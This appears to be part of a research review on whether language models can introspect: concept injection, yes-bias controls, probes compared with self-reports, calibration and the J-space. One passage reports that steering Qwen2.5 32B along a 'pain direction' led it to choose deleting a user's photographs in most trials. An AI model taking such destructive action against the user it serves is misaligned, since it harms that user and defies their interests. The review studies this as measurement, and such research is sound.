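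Lederman and Mahowald also tested whether the reports are about the model itself. They injected a concept into Qwen, showed it a different model's conversation, and asked whether someone had injected a concept into that other model. At many injection layers, Qwen answered yes about the other model as often as about itself, although it had no evidence about the other model. But at some early layers, it answered yes much more often about itself. An earlier version of their paper interpreted this gap as evidence that the model has direct access to its own states.

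Lederman and Mahowald later withdrew that interpretation. The prompt about the other model was much longer because it included the whole conversation. When they wrote equally long prompts in which the model in the conversation was Qwen itself, detection at the early layers fell to about the same level, so the length of the prompt had produced the gap. Some of the gap returned with a short question about another model, but this version gave the other model an unfamiliar role in the dialogue, and they no longer rely much on that result.

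### A general shift towards "yes"

An injection could also make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose usual answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. Lederman and Mahowald asked 20 such questions, with 750 injection trials for each. Of the questions each model had answered no to without an injection, only one per model showed a clear rise in yes answers. Llama's was whether snakes have eyelids, and Qwen's was whether it had a special interest in fruits.

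Counting answers can miss a shift, however, as *Introspection or Entropy* points out. A model's probability of answering yes rather than no is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where z is the difference between the raw scores, or logits, that it gives the two words. Suppose an injection adds 3 to z on every question. If the model starts at −4 on the detection question, its probability of saying yes rises from 1.8 to 27 per cent, which would look much like Lindsey's result. If it starts at −10 on whether the Earth is flat, the same shift takes it from almost zero to 0.09 per cent, and a hundred trials would probably contain no yes at all. *Introspection or Entropy* found that injection did raise the logit for "yes" on unrelated questions. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) raises the same objection to yes-or-no tests of detection.

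It is therefore better to compare changes in z. Lederman and Mahowald estimated the odds of yes against no at each layer of their two models. In trials where the model ended up denying an injection, those odds were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than normal in the middle layers. On the unrelated questions, injection mostly lowered them. That is evidence against a uniform shift in these models, though a researcher cited by Macar and colleagues found similar shifts on both kinds of question in Mistral 22B. The same researcher also found that Mistral 22B could detect injections above chance in a task without a yes-or-no answer, which a bias towards "yes" cannot explain.

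The unrelated questions also lack the framing of the injection prompt, which mentions experiments and controls. Lederman and Mahowald kept this framing and changed the claim. At one of the settings where Qwen's detection seemed most genuine, it reported feeling as though it had hands 29 per cent of the time, and agreed in 16 per cent of coherent replies that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Without an injection, it always denied the claim about the cow. Detection rates at comparable settings were higher, at 30 to 60 per cent, but the injection may account for a good part of them by making Qwen more likely to agree with strange claims in this format.

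A related possibility is that injection makes the model less certain of everything. This would pull z towards zero, so the model would occasionally say yes where it had confidently said no. Yes answers should then become more common wherever no is the default, but Lederman and Mahowald's odds on the unrelated questions moved in the opposite direction.

Macar and colleagues tested a more specific version of the yes-shift, in which some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that promotes "yes". If this explained every detection, a vector and its reverse would never both trigger one. They took pairs of concepts that Gemma 3 27B was good at detecting, subtracted one vector from the other, and injected the difference in both directions. In 23 per cent of pairs, the model reported an injection for both directions. A single "yes" direction can't produce this result, but it could occur if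 injecting a vector in either direction made the model less certain.

### Reports that follow the examples

Many experiments put worked examples in the prompt to show the model how to report. In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, Konrad tested whether reports still depend on an intervention in the model's activations when those examples change. Three open models reported on emotion-like states under such interventions. When the examples came from a different source than the intervention, the reports moved towards the answers in the examples. Linking the question explicitly to the intervention reduced this effect.

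If an experimenter always shows the model examples that match the intervention, its reports will look accurate whether they depend on its activations or copy the pattern in the examples. Konrad recommends changing the examples while keeping the intervention fixed, which should not affect a genuine report. Lindsey's prompt contains no worked examples, so copying can't explain the Claude results. Copying is a more serious concern for experiments in which models learn from examples what to report.

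### Predicting labels computed from activations

The experiment of this kind that Singh and colleagues re-examined was by Li Ji-An and colleagues. It starts with short sentences about everyday conduct, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". The experimenter records the model's activation h for each sentence and multiplies it by a chosen direction w to get a score,

s = w · h.

Ji-An and colleagues then split the scores into two groups and labeled each sentence by its group. They gave the model up to several hundred labeled sentences and asked it to label a new one, without explaining what the labels meant. They interpreted success as a sign that models can monitor their activations.

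One way they chose the direction was to train a probe to separate ethical from unethical conduct. The resulting labels nearly match an ordinary moral judgement, so a model could learn from the examples that one label goes with bad behaviour. Singh and colleagues removed this clue by shuffling the moral labels before training the probe, which lowered accuracy almost to the floor. The new direction is still present in the activations, so a model with full access to them could in principle report it perfectly.

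The other direction was a principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most, and it need not match any obvious property of the sentence. The labels based on this direction are the ones that Singh and colleagues could predict from the unprocessed input, using a classifier with no more examples than the model had.

Singh and colleagues found the same problem in an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which models had to report how strongly they held a belief when the prompt contradicted what they had learned, for example by stating that the capital of France is Rome. The experimenters measured the strength of each belief from the model's activations and sorted it into one of three levels. Singh and colleagues gave a classifier only the representations of two words, such as "France" and "Rome".

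| Model and belief | Model's own accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, known fact | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, contradicting claim | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, known fact | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, contradicting claim | 42% | 50% |

Nothing in the classifier's input showed that there was a contradiction. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier relied on something as simple as how common the words are, since models recall facts about common names more reliably than facts about rare ones.

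These controls show that the tasks don't require privileged access, but not that the models lack it. A model might use privileged access and get the same answers as the classifier. The failure on shuffled labels is also weaker evidence than it seems, because an arbitrary direction among thousands may not be used by any part of the model. A model could have access to the states it does use and still be unable to find this one.

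### Caused by a state or about it

Concept injection avoids the problem of clues in the input, since the text is the same whether or not a concept is injected. Singh and colleagues accept that it satisfies the condition of privileged access, but it may not meet their second condition, second-order computation. This requires the report to rest on a representation of the internal state as a state of the model, not merely to be caused by that state.

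Their example is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation's overall size exceeds a threshold. Injecting a large vector would trigger the message, and the message would be correct. But nothing in the rule represents the activation or the fact that it was altered, just as the bimetallic strip in a thermostat bends with the temperature without representing it. Every layer of a language model takes earlier activations as input, so dependence on them can't distinguish introspection from ordinary processing.

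Lindsey includes a similar requirement in the definition of introspective awareness but acknowledges that the experiments do not directly show that the model meets it. The indirect argument is that an impulse to say "bread" doesn't by itself produce a "yes" when the model is asked whether it has an unusual thought, so the model must first have registered something about the impulse. This argument has a gap, because the threshold rule also produces a "yes" in response to an unusual state without representing that state.

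Behavioural scores cannot settle this, because a monitor and an alarm could give identical answers. Singh and colleagues suggest looking for an internal feature that responds to the relevant kinds of abnormality in general, that the model also uses for other purposes such as expressing caution, and that can be separated from simple cues. For example, a feature that is supposed to represent an injection should respond to injections that leave the activation's size unchanged, but not to large activations that occur naturally. Even this evidence would not be conclusive, because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another.

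A researcher can use a model's self-reports as a baseline even if they only flag unusual activations, provided they do so reliably. But reliable reports of oddly large activations give no reason to expect accurate reports about ordinary states, such as a plan or an assumption about the user.

### The mechanism and the training behind it

Macar, Lindsey and colleagues looked for the mechanism inside Gemma 3 27B. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62, and the model detected about 39 per cent of them. To trace what happened after the injection, they used transcoders, which break a layer's computation into many separate features that researchers can switch on or off.

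Macar and colleagues found two groups of features. The later group, which they call gates, promotes the answer "No". Gates are active when nothing has been injected and switch off when a vector or its opposite is injected strongly. The earlier group, which they call evidence carriers, is very large. Each evidence carrier responds to pushes in its own direction, so together they cover many possible injections. Some relate to the injected concept, such as geological terms for "granite", while others respond to interjections and changes of tone in informal text. When enough evidence carriers are active, they suppress the gates, and the model no longer defaults to "No".

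Interventions support this account. Removing the injection's effect on the 200 strongest gates cut detection from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. Giving the gates their injected values when nothing was injected made the model report an injection up to 25 per cent of the time. Switching off the evidence carriers for the most important gate roughly doubled its activity. The model could still name the concept fairly often when the gates were held at their normal values, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that detecting and naming are separate.

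The circuit is more elaborate than a threshold on size or a single "yes" direction, and it responds to many kinds of disturbance. This is progress by the standards of Singh and colleagues, who ask for generality among other things. But a general anomaly detector could also say "No" by default and stop doing so when enough unusual features are active. Measuring the same gates on a gaslight prompt would be informative, because if they switched off there too, they would be responding to oddity rather than to injection.

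Macar and colleagues also traced when the ability appears in training, using OLMo 3.1 32B because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage. The ability appeared during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred reply more likely and the other less likely. To find out which part of DPO was responsible, the researchers ran several short trainings of their own, starting from the copy made before DPO.

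| Training | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate (points) |
|---|---|
| Released copy after supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
| Released copy after DPO | +9.8 |
| Own DPO | +14.4 |
| Own fine-tuning on preferred replies only | −13.5 |
| Own DPO with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
| Own DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

After supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate sample replies, OLMo reported injections more often when there were none. Its reports became informative only with training that contrasted good replies with bad ones, such as direct preference optimization (DPO). Any of the topics in the data was enough, so the model did not need examples of injection or introspection. Even after the researchers' own DPO, OLMo detected and correctly named only 7 per cent of injected concepts.

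Before post-training, Gemma reported an injection in about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not there was one. After post-training, it reported one in about 39 per cent of trials with an injection at strength 4 and in no trials without an injection. Post-training seems to have taught the model to deny injected thoughts by default, and injections interfere with that denial. The gates' behaviour is consistent with this explanation, since their typical response to the strength of an injection was much weaker before post-training.

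A model's trained reluctance to claim mental states can also hide detections and lower its score. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations responsible for refusing requests, the detection rate at strength 2 rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and the false alarm rate from 0 to 7.3 per cent. The prompt also affects false alarms. Gemma gave none when told to be sceptical or offered another chance to talk about a concept of its choice, but it reported injections that had not happened when the question was part of a story about an AI.

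### Null results and closed models

Other studies find no such ability in open models. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the computation of eight models from seven families, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, while they worked on standard benchmark questions. The models were then asked whether anything had changed. In some trials, nothing had been changed. Ferrara also planned comparisons with an observer that saw only the text and with random changes that disrupted the output equally, but the disruption matched for only one model.

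The main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen trial with a change gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen sham, with ties counting as half. For yes-or-no answers it reduces to

AUROC = ½ + ½ · (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

Chance is a score of 0.5, and a model that reported 20 per cent of injections with no false alarms, as Opus 4.1 did, would score 0.60. Ferrara's models scored 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs of trials, which is enough trials to rule out an advantage of more than 0.15 percentage points. The scoring can register success, since a model specially trained to report such changes scored almost 1.0. Probes could also usually detect from the activations that a change had occurred.

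The result is strong evidence about small models under these conditions, but it does not contradict the positive findings in larger ones. Ferrara's models were all smaller than Gemma 3 27B, and many of the changes were not concept vectors. Lindsey had already found that Claude was much worse at noticing random vectors.

Disagreements about a single model are harder to explain by size. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* found no successes by Lindsey's criteria in the model that Lederman and Mahowald had studied. But this replication tested only two concepts, "love" and capitals, mainly at layer 84 of 126. Lindsey's best layer in Claude was also two thirds of the way through, but it was not a good guide to Llama. In Lederman and Mahowald's data, Llama's rate of correct naming was 12.9 per cent at layer 30 and below 1 per cent at layer 80, so a search with two concepts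 at a late layer could easily find nothing.

In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models in December 2026, a little over a year after Lindsey's. Shiller also examined the relationship between accurate reports and models' tendency to deny having mental states, and how much of the evidence could be explained without introspection. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspective access, which weakens the case for introspection without refuting it.

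Shiller also argues that a failed replication in Llama or Qwen doesn't show that Claude would fail, because the models most likely to introspect are closed and only the companies that built them can inject anything into their activations. But if open models give similar replies for reasons unrelated to introspection, Claude's replies are weaker evidence of introspection than they first seemed. Shiller therefore puts the burden of proof on researchers with access to the closed models. Anthropic could meet part of that burden by running Singh and colleagues' three-way test on Claude.

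## Information a model holds but does not report

Ferrara altered the computation of small open models and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers were no better than chance, but probes, which are classifiers trained on labelled examples, could usually detect the change from the activations. The information was therefore decodable but not reportable. Such gaps are the main argument for reading activations instead of asking, but they have several possible causes, some of which have little to do with the information a model holds about itself.

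### Why decodable information may go unused

A probe learns which combinations of numbers in a model's activations go with which label. The model has not had this training, and its later layers may ignore the combination that the probe relies on. A probe can therefore recover information that the model does not use.

To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers can remove it and see whether the model behaves differently. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced this test. In its simplest form, the probe reads a single direction w of length 1, and the researchers subtract whatever the activation h contains along that direction:

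h̃ = h − (w · h) · w.

Removing a probe's direction w from an activation tests whether the model needs the information the probe read. If w is (1, 0) and the activation is (4, 7), the new activation is (0, 7). If the model then does its task as well as before, it probably wasn't relying on that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, pairs this test with activation patching, which tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour. Researchers copy the relevant part of one text's activations into another's and see whether the output shifts accordingly. Both tests can mislead. For example, removing one property may damage others or leave copies of it elsewhere.

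A probe can also find a direction that detects errors but does not help correct them. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) cites experiments by Roy and colleagues in which probes found directions that detected signs of hallucination, but steering the model along them did not correct the errors.

### A planted location

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, compared a probe with a model's own answers on the same trials. OLMo 3 32B read nine short numbered sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly", while the researchers added a vector to its activations over the words of one sentence. They then asked the model which sentence had been altered. They took the highest-scoring digit from 1 to 9 as its answer, so a guess would be right one time in nine. The probe chose among the same nine sentences using the activation at the last token of the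 prompt.

The researchers followed both scores through OLMo's training, using the checkpoints its developers have released. The injected vector was four times as long as a typical activation.

| Copy of the model | Layer of injection | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion training tokens | 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model | 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

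After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the probe was almost perfect, while the model's answers were at chance. In the released base model, trained on trillions more tokens, the probe's accuracy was less than a point higher, while the accuracy of the answers had risen by 78 points. Training after the first 8.4 billion tokens therefore mainly connected the location to the answer, rather than making it easier to decode. The early model may have been unable to follow the question. The comparison also favours the probe, because it learned from 288 labelled examples and the model was given none.

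Even on the untrained network, the probe was right 37.2 per cent of the time, compared with 11.3 per cent when the researchers shuffled the labels. In a separate test on networks with random weights, with no question in the prompt, a probe located a stronger injection 21.5 per cent of the time after 256 further tokens of text. A large enough disturbance leaves a trace in everything the network computes afterwards, whatever its weights. An untrained network has no self-knowledge to express, so a high probe score can't show that a model has any.

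The result also makes the base model's 89.6 per cent weaker evidence of introspection. If the location is this easy to recover, a model can report it without any general ability to inspect its own computation. Rubin and colleagues draw this conclusion, but note that they have not shown that the model uses the same features as the probe.

The layer 6 row shows how much the result depends on the injection. A researcher who tried only that layer would have concluded that the model could seldom report the location. Rubin and colleagues chose layer 0 for their main comparison after trying many settings, so 89.6 per cent is close to the model's best result.

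The base model scored well on a question that requires it to pick a sentence. A tendency to answer "no" can't lower its score, because "no" is not an option. Macar and colleagues found that a related OLMo model's reports of injections became informative only with preference training, but their question allowed the model to deny that anything had happened. This difference could explain why the two results seem to conflict.

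### A planted emotion

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg found a direction in the activations of open models that separates descriptions of pain from matched descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant states. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether models report this "pain direction" when an experimenter adds it to their activations. The name refers to the sentences used to find the direction and does not imply that the models feel anything.

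Ferrara added the direction while Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B or Qwen2.5 32B read a neutral task and wrote an answer. In a new turn, the model had to say whether anything had changed and choose among pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push and nothing. The injection also changed the wording of the answer, so the model might have inferred the emotion from its own text. To control for this, Ferrara repeated each question with the same altered text but no injection. Only accuracy above the level in this text-only control could be attributed to the activations.

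The models almost never named pain. In 35 of 36 combinations, across three wordings and four strengths, the two smaller models never named it. These combinations included a version of Qwen with its trained denial of feelings removed. In the remaining combination, Llama named pain in 4 of 120 trials, and in 3 of the same 120 from the text alone. Qwen2.5 32B named it in none of 2,880 trials.

The information had nevertheless reached the point where the model produces its answer. A probe at the last layer could distinguish seven conditions, including pain, sadness and no injection, with 99.5 per cent accuracy in Llama and 84 per cent in the smaller Qwen. Probes using the altered text alone reached at most 55 per cent.

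Injecting the pain direction also changed what the models did. Qwen2.5 32B had to choose between a button that deletes the user's photographs and one that turns on a desk lamp. It never deleted the photographs without an injection, but it did so in 80 per cent of trials with the pain direction, 29 per cent with the sadness direction and about 23 per cent with a random direction. This is better evidence than a probe score that the model uses something represented along the pain direction.

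In a related task, Ferrara asked for a report after each choice. The larger Qwen did not name pain in any of the 1,212 trials with the direction active, including 373 in which it had just made a choice that harmed the user. The behavioural effect is harder to interpret in this task, because part of it was a preference for the first option. With the direction active, the model deleted the photographs 92 per cent of the time when the prompt described that button first, and 16 per cent when the prompt described it second.

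"Pain" may be the wrong word for this state. When Llama completed sentences ending in "I feel:" with the direction active, it wrote words such as "guilty" and "stupid", and never a word for physical pain. If the state is closer to shame, none of the options describes it well. Qwen2.5 32B could still have reported that something had changed, but without the adapter that removes trained denial, it reported no change in all 17,640 cases.

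Asking while the injection was still active did not help either. At roughly the strength that Tagliabue and colleagues had used, no model named pain in more than 1.9 per cent of reports. At a higher strength, Llama named pain in 37.8 per cent of reports. In a control with the same steering, however, it also found pain in 38.3 per cent of neutral passages written by someone else, so the injection was affecting all its judgements about emotion.

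A model with no injection read the steered answers as someone else's writing and recognised pain in 15 to 79 per cent of them, depending on which model had written them. With only the text, it did better at recognising pain than the model that had the state in its activations.

In Qwen, injecting joy, calm or the idea of the ocean often raised the probability of the matching answer more than that of any other, although it seldom changed which answer was most probable. Injecting pain or sadness never produced such an increase by Ferrara's criteria. A test that uses only one kind of state could therefore give the wrong impression of what a model can report.

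### A signal that fades before the answer

In the pain experiment, the last layer's output did not favour the correct answer. *Latent Introspection* describes a case where a signal for the correct answer appears inside the model and then fades.

The researchers injected a concept into the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first exchange of a conversation. They then removed the vector, asked whether the model detected an injected thought, and started its reply with "The answer is". They tracked the model's prediction for the next word using the logit lens, which takes the step that normally turns the last layer's activation into word probabilities and applies it to earlier layers. The difference between trials with and without an injection appeared at about layer 48 of 64. It was largest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" came close to 100 per cent after an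 injection. The difference then fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

With a bare prompt, almost no sign of the injection remained in the model's output. The probability of "yes" was 0.2 per cent without an injection and 0.3 per cent with one. The researchers then added a document explaining how a model's earlier activations remain available to later processing, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper on concept injection. This raised the probability of "yes" after an injection to 39.9 per cent, while the false-alarm rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

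That increase is far too large to come from a shift towards "yes" that affects all questions equally, because injection moved the answers to plain factual questions by less than 0.2 points. But it moved the answers to questions that often confuse models, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points, so greater uncertainty may explain some of the increase.

The wording of the question mattered as much as the document. The researchers scored each prompt by the average of its detection rate and its rate of correct denials, so chance is 50 per cent. The direct question about an injected thought scored 50 per cent alone and 70 with the document. A vaguer question, whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", scored 68 per cent alone and 84 with meaningless filler text. The vaguer question may be easier because, as the researchers acknowledge, a model can answer it from the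 concept itself without detecting that anyone has interfered.

Adding the document had the opposite effect on Llama 3.3 70B, whose score on the direct question fell from 75 per cent to 38 per cent. A prompt that reveals hidden information in one model can therefore suppress it in another, so a single prompt can't give a fair baseline for both.

The researchers suggest three reasons for the fading but test none of them. Assistant training may discourage claims to unusual abilities, text in which a language model reports its own states may be rare, or the model may default to "no" on unfamiliar questions. Macar and colleagues found "gates" in Gemma that promote "No" unless enough unusual features are active. These would fit the first explanation, but nobody has yet shown that Qwen's late layers work the same way.

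### Confidence in an answer

Injected vectors are artificial, and a model may never have had a reason to report them. It is more natural for a model to represent whether it is about to answer a question correctly, and this information matters to anyone who relies on the answer.

Probes can often predict this before the model has written anything. *No Answer Needed* (2025) builds a probe from the activations at the last token of a question by subtracting one average from another:

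w = μ(correct) − μ(incorrect).

One average is over questions the model went on to answer correctly, and the other is over questions it went on to answer incorrectly. The model is more likely to answer a new question correctly if the question's activation lies further along w. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that a probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.881, where 0.5 is chance, whether a program would pass its tests. Prompt length alone reached 0.657, so some of a task's difficulty can be predicted without access to the model.

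Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, compared probes with the probabilities that models state. Their main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, answers questions about future events and gives a probability that its answer is right. They measured the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

which sorts N forecasts into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its number of forecasts n_b. When this model stated a probability of about 93 per cent, it was right only 70 per cent of the time, a gap of 23 points. Its overall error was 0.093, and the probe's was 0.044.

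The stated probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones just as well as the probe did, with an AUROC of 0.758 against 0.756, so the probe's advantage does not show that the model held information about its reliability that it did not report. The stated probabilities were on the wrong scale, while the probe had been fitted to the outcomes of thousands of earlier forecasts. A researcher could use the same outcomes to correct the stated probabilities.

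Sarfati and colleagues tried such a correction on maths problems, with a model trained to state its confidence well. The corrected statements had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), but the probe ranked the answers better.

Two general-purpose models had larger gaps between the probe and the stated probability. Using the probe instead of the stated probability reduced calibration error from 0.287 to 0.054 in GLM-4.7-Flash and from 0.255 to 0.102 in GLM-4.5-Air. In GLM-4.5-Air, the probe also ranked forecasts better, and its 0.11 AUROC advantage remained after the researchers removed responses whose written reasoning revealed the probability. This model's activations therefore contained useful information that its stated probability lacked.

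### Words a model can't find

Even a probe that predicts correctness better than the model's stated confidence may be detecting how hard the question is, which is more a fact about the question than about the model. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, checked for this in a study of word-finding. They gave six open models 2,406 definitions in English or Chinese and asked for the word. They counted a failure when a model produced no acceptable word in 21 attempts.

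The models sometimes failed to produce a word they held. For a definition of "unilateralism", Qwen2.5 72B answered "isolationism" all 21 times, but it picked the right word from four options every time. When told that the word began with "u", it gave the right answer in all 20 attempts. Across the English failures, the success rate was 11.2 per cent on a plain retry and 61.6 per cent when the prompt included the first letter. The models may have retrieved the word or searched for one that fitted both clues, and the experiment can't fully separate these explanations.

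Before each attempt, Xia and colleagues also asked the model how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that it could pick the word out of four options. These ratings predicted whether it would name the word no better than chance. A version of the question designed to make models use the whole scale reached an AUROC of at most 0.59. But when the researchers asked a yes-or-no question instead, the probability of the token "Yes" predicted success reliably better than chance, as did a probe on the activations. Anyone with access to token probabilities can therefore get more information from a self-report than its written answer contains, without extra computation.

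These signals are informative, but they don't amount to self-knowledge. In Chinese, four simple measures of an item's difficulty predicted failure better than any of the probes. In both languages, so did the average failure rate of the other five models on the same word. Xia and colleagues therefore recommend the probe as a warning that an answer may be wrong, but do not treat it as a measure of the model's awareness of its own state.

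The models could also reply that a word was on the tip of their tongue. If such replies were accurate, they would be more common for words the model could recognise but not name than for words it could neither recognise nor name. When Xia and colleagues asked after a failed attempt, the odds of this reply were 1.06 times as high for words the model could recognise as for words it could not, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.50. How often a model gave the reply depended mostly on its model family.

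### What a numeric rating measures

A rating may also fail because asking for it changes the state being rated. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested this in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They generated 100 ten-turn conversations with each model and, after every reply, asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was "right now". They left these questions out of the continuing conversation so earlier ratings could not affect later ones.

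The researchers compared the ratings with probes trained on replies in which the model had acted out each state or its opposite. The probes passed two checks. Steering a model along them changed the tone of its replies in the expected direction, and when the researchers told the model to write in a happier or more focused way, the probes gave its replies higher scores.

Where the rating and the probe had a significant positive association, the probe's score over the reply before the question explained an average of 2.0 per cent of the variation in ratings. The probe's score at the token where the model was about to give its rating explained 13.6 per cent. Over the ten turns, the probe scores for wellbeing, interest and focus fell while the ratings of all three rose. Martorell and Bianchi calculated each rating from the probabilities of all ten digits, so the coarseness of a single written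 digit can't explain the weak association.

Martorell and Bianchi measured the effect of the question itself by comparing the probe's score just after it with the score at the same position after the user's real next message. The typical difference was 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous reply caused an equally large difference, so the shift has little to do with being asked about feelings. The activations over the earlier reply are unchanged, so the model can still draw on that earlier state when it answers, but Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that it does.

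Steering a model along a probe's direction changed the matching rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, so the rating is not arbitrary. But it was not specific to the state in the question. It followed the probe for that state more closely than each of the other three probes in only 9 of the 32 combinations. It was also associated nearly as strongly with the model's rating of how the user felt as with its rating of how "the assistant" seemed. The ratings seem to measure a general impression that the model forms once it has read the question. They reveal very little about the model's state during the conversation, and those from larger models were no more informative.

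The stronger link after the question may be partly an artefact, because the model is already preparing its rating at that token and the probe may be detecting that rating as well as the emotion.

### A small set of reportable representations

None of these experiments explains why a model reports some of the information it holds but not the rest. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic argue that a model can report only what it represents in a small part of its activations, which they call the J-space.

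They find this part with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer ℓ, they calculate how a small change in the activation there would change the final layer's activations at the same token and at later ones, and average this over a thousand texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ)).

W normally turns the final activation into a score for each word, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This gives a ranked list of words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to write at some point. The logit lens is the special case where J_ℓ leaves the activation unchanged.

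Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer, and the J-space consists of combinations of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. If reports come only from the J-space, a probe that can use the whole activation should often recover information that the model can't state.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 silently chose a sport and then named it. The J-lens ranked "Soccer" highly just before the model gave that answer. When the researchers replaced the soccer direction with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". The swap shows that the direction affects the report, but other representations of the sport might have had the same effect.

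Gurnee and colleagues took the kind of concept vector that Lindsey had injected and separated the part in the J-space, which held only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance, from the remainder. They scaled both parts to the same size and used each to replace the item the model had chosen with another. The J-space part brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, and the remainder did so in 5 per cent. The remainder's effect vanished when the researchers held the J-space at its normal values, which suggests that the remainder had worked by changing the J-space in later layers.

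A model can also use information without sending it through the J-space. Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When Claude was asked to name the language, it said French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish.

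What enters the J-space also depends on what the model is asked to do. When the model had to predict the next word of a passage about past events, it used the right tense, but "past" did not appear in the J-lens. When the researchers first asked when the events took place, "past" appeared while the model was reading the same text. Some information may therefore be reportable only if the model is asked about it before reading.

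The evidence that the J-space is a route to report is good but limited. The J-lens selects directions by their effect on the model's words, so those directions are bound to have some connection with what the model reports. Comparing the part of a concept vector inside the J-space with the remainder is more informative, because the remainder could have carried the concept to the answer but mostly didn't. In the test with injected thoughts, the researchers began the model's reply with a claim that it had detected one, so the test measured whether the model could name an injected concept, but not whether it could notice one.

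The lens can also identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues describe it as an approximate and incomplete picture of what the model can report. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses the method mathematically and finds that averaging introduces a bias, and that the lens mainly predicts words the model will write soon. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lens favours directions whose effects persist and stay consistent as they pass through the network. The paper takes no position on whether these directions form a "global workspace", a term borrowed from a theory of how the brain makes some information available for speech and reasoning.

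The account would explain some of the failures in the injection studies. Random vectors, which Lindsey's models rarely detected, should have only a small component in the J-space. The same may be true of the pain direction, since adding it did not raise the probability of "pain" in Llama's answers. Anthropic has released code for applying the lens to open models, so researchers can test this.

### Finding the cause of a failed report

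When a model doesn't report a state, its activations may lack the information, the information may be present but unable to affect what the model says, training may have taught the model to deny the state, or the question may be poor. Each explanation needs a different test.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Train simple and flexible probes, and compare them with predictions from the text alone | No probe does better than the text |
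| Trained denial | Remove the tendency to deny, or test the model before assistant training | Correct reports rise much more than false alarms |
| Poor question | Change the wording and the context, and read the probabilities of the possible answers | Another wording gives accurate reports |
| No route to the model's words | Copy the relevant activations to the point where the model answers | The report still doesn't change, although probes succeed |

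It makes sense to start by rewording the question, since this takes very little effort. In *Latent Introspection*, adding a page of text to the bare prompt largely removed a failure that a researcher might otherwise have attributed to the model. Any new wording also needs to be tested on trials with no injection, because a prompt can increase correct reports just by making the model say "yes" more often.

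A probe can miss information that is present in a model's activations, so a failed probe is limited evidence that the information is absent. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used probes to predict whether models would solve a problem. When GPT-OSS-20B reasoned at length, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64, but a small neural network trained on the same activations reached 0.76. The activations therefore contained predictive information that the linear probe could not use.

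Removing a model's denial can uncover accurate reports or only change its standard answer, and the false-alarm rate helps distinguish the two. When Macar and colleagues suppressed the refusal direction in Gemma, detection rose far more than false alarms did, so denial had been hiding accurate reports. Ferrara asked a version of Qwen2.5 7B with its denial of feelings removed whether it had noticed an injected pattern. The model reported "a pattern with no emotional character" in at least 90 per cent of trials in every condition, including those with no injection, so removing the denial had only given it a new standard answer.

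The most likely remaining explanation for the pain results is that the models lack a route from the internal state to the report, since probes detected the state but rewording the question and removing denial didn't help. Ferrara also trained small additions to the models to report the injected states, and with these the models did so perfectly on new tasks. But after training on six states, Qwen named five others correctly in at most 6 per cent of trials, and called sadness "pain" every time. The training may therefore have created a route for only those six states rather than revealing an existing one.

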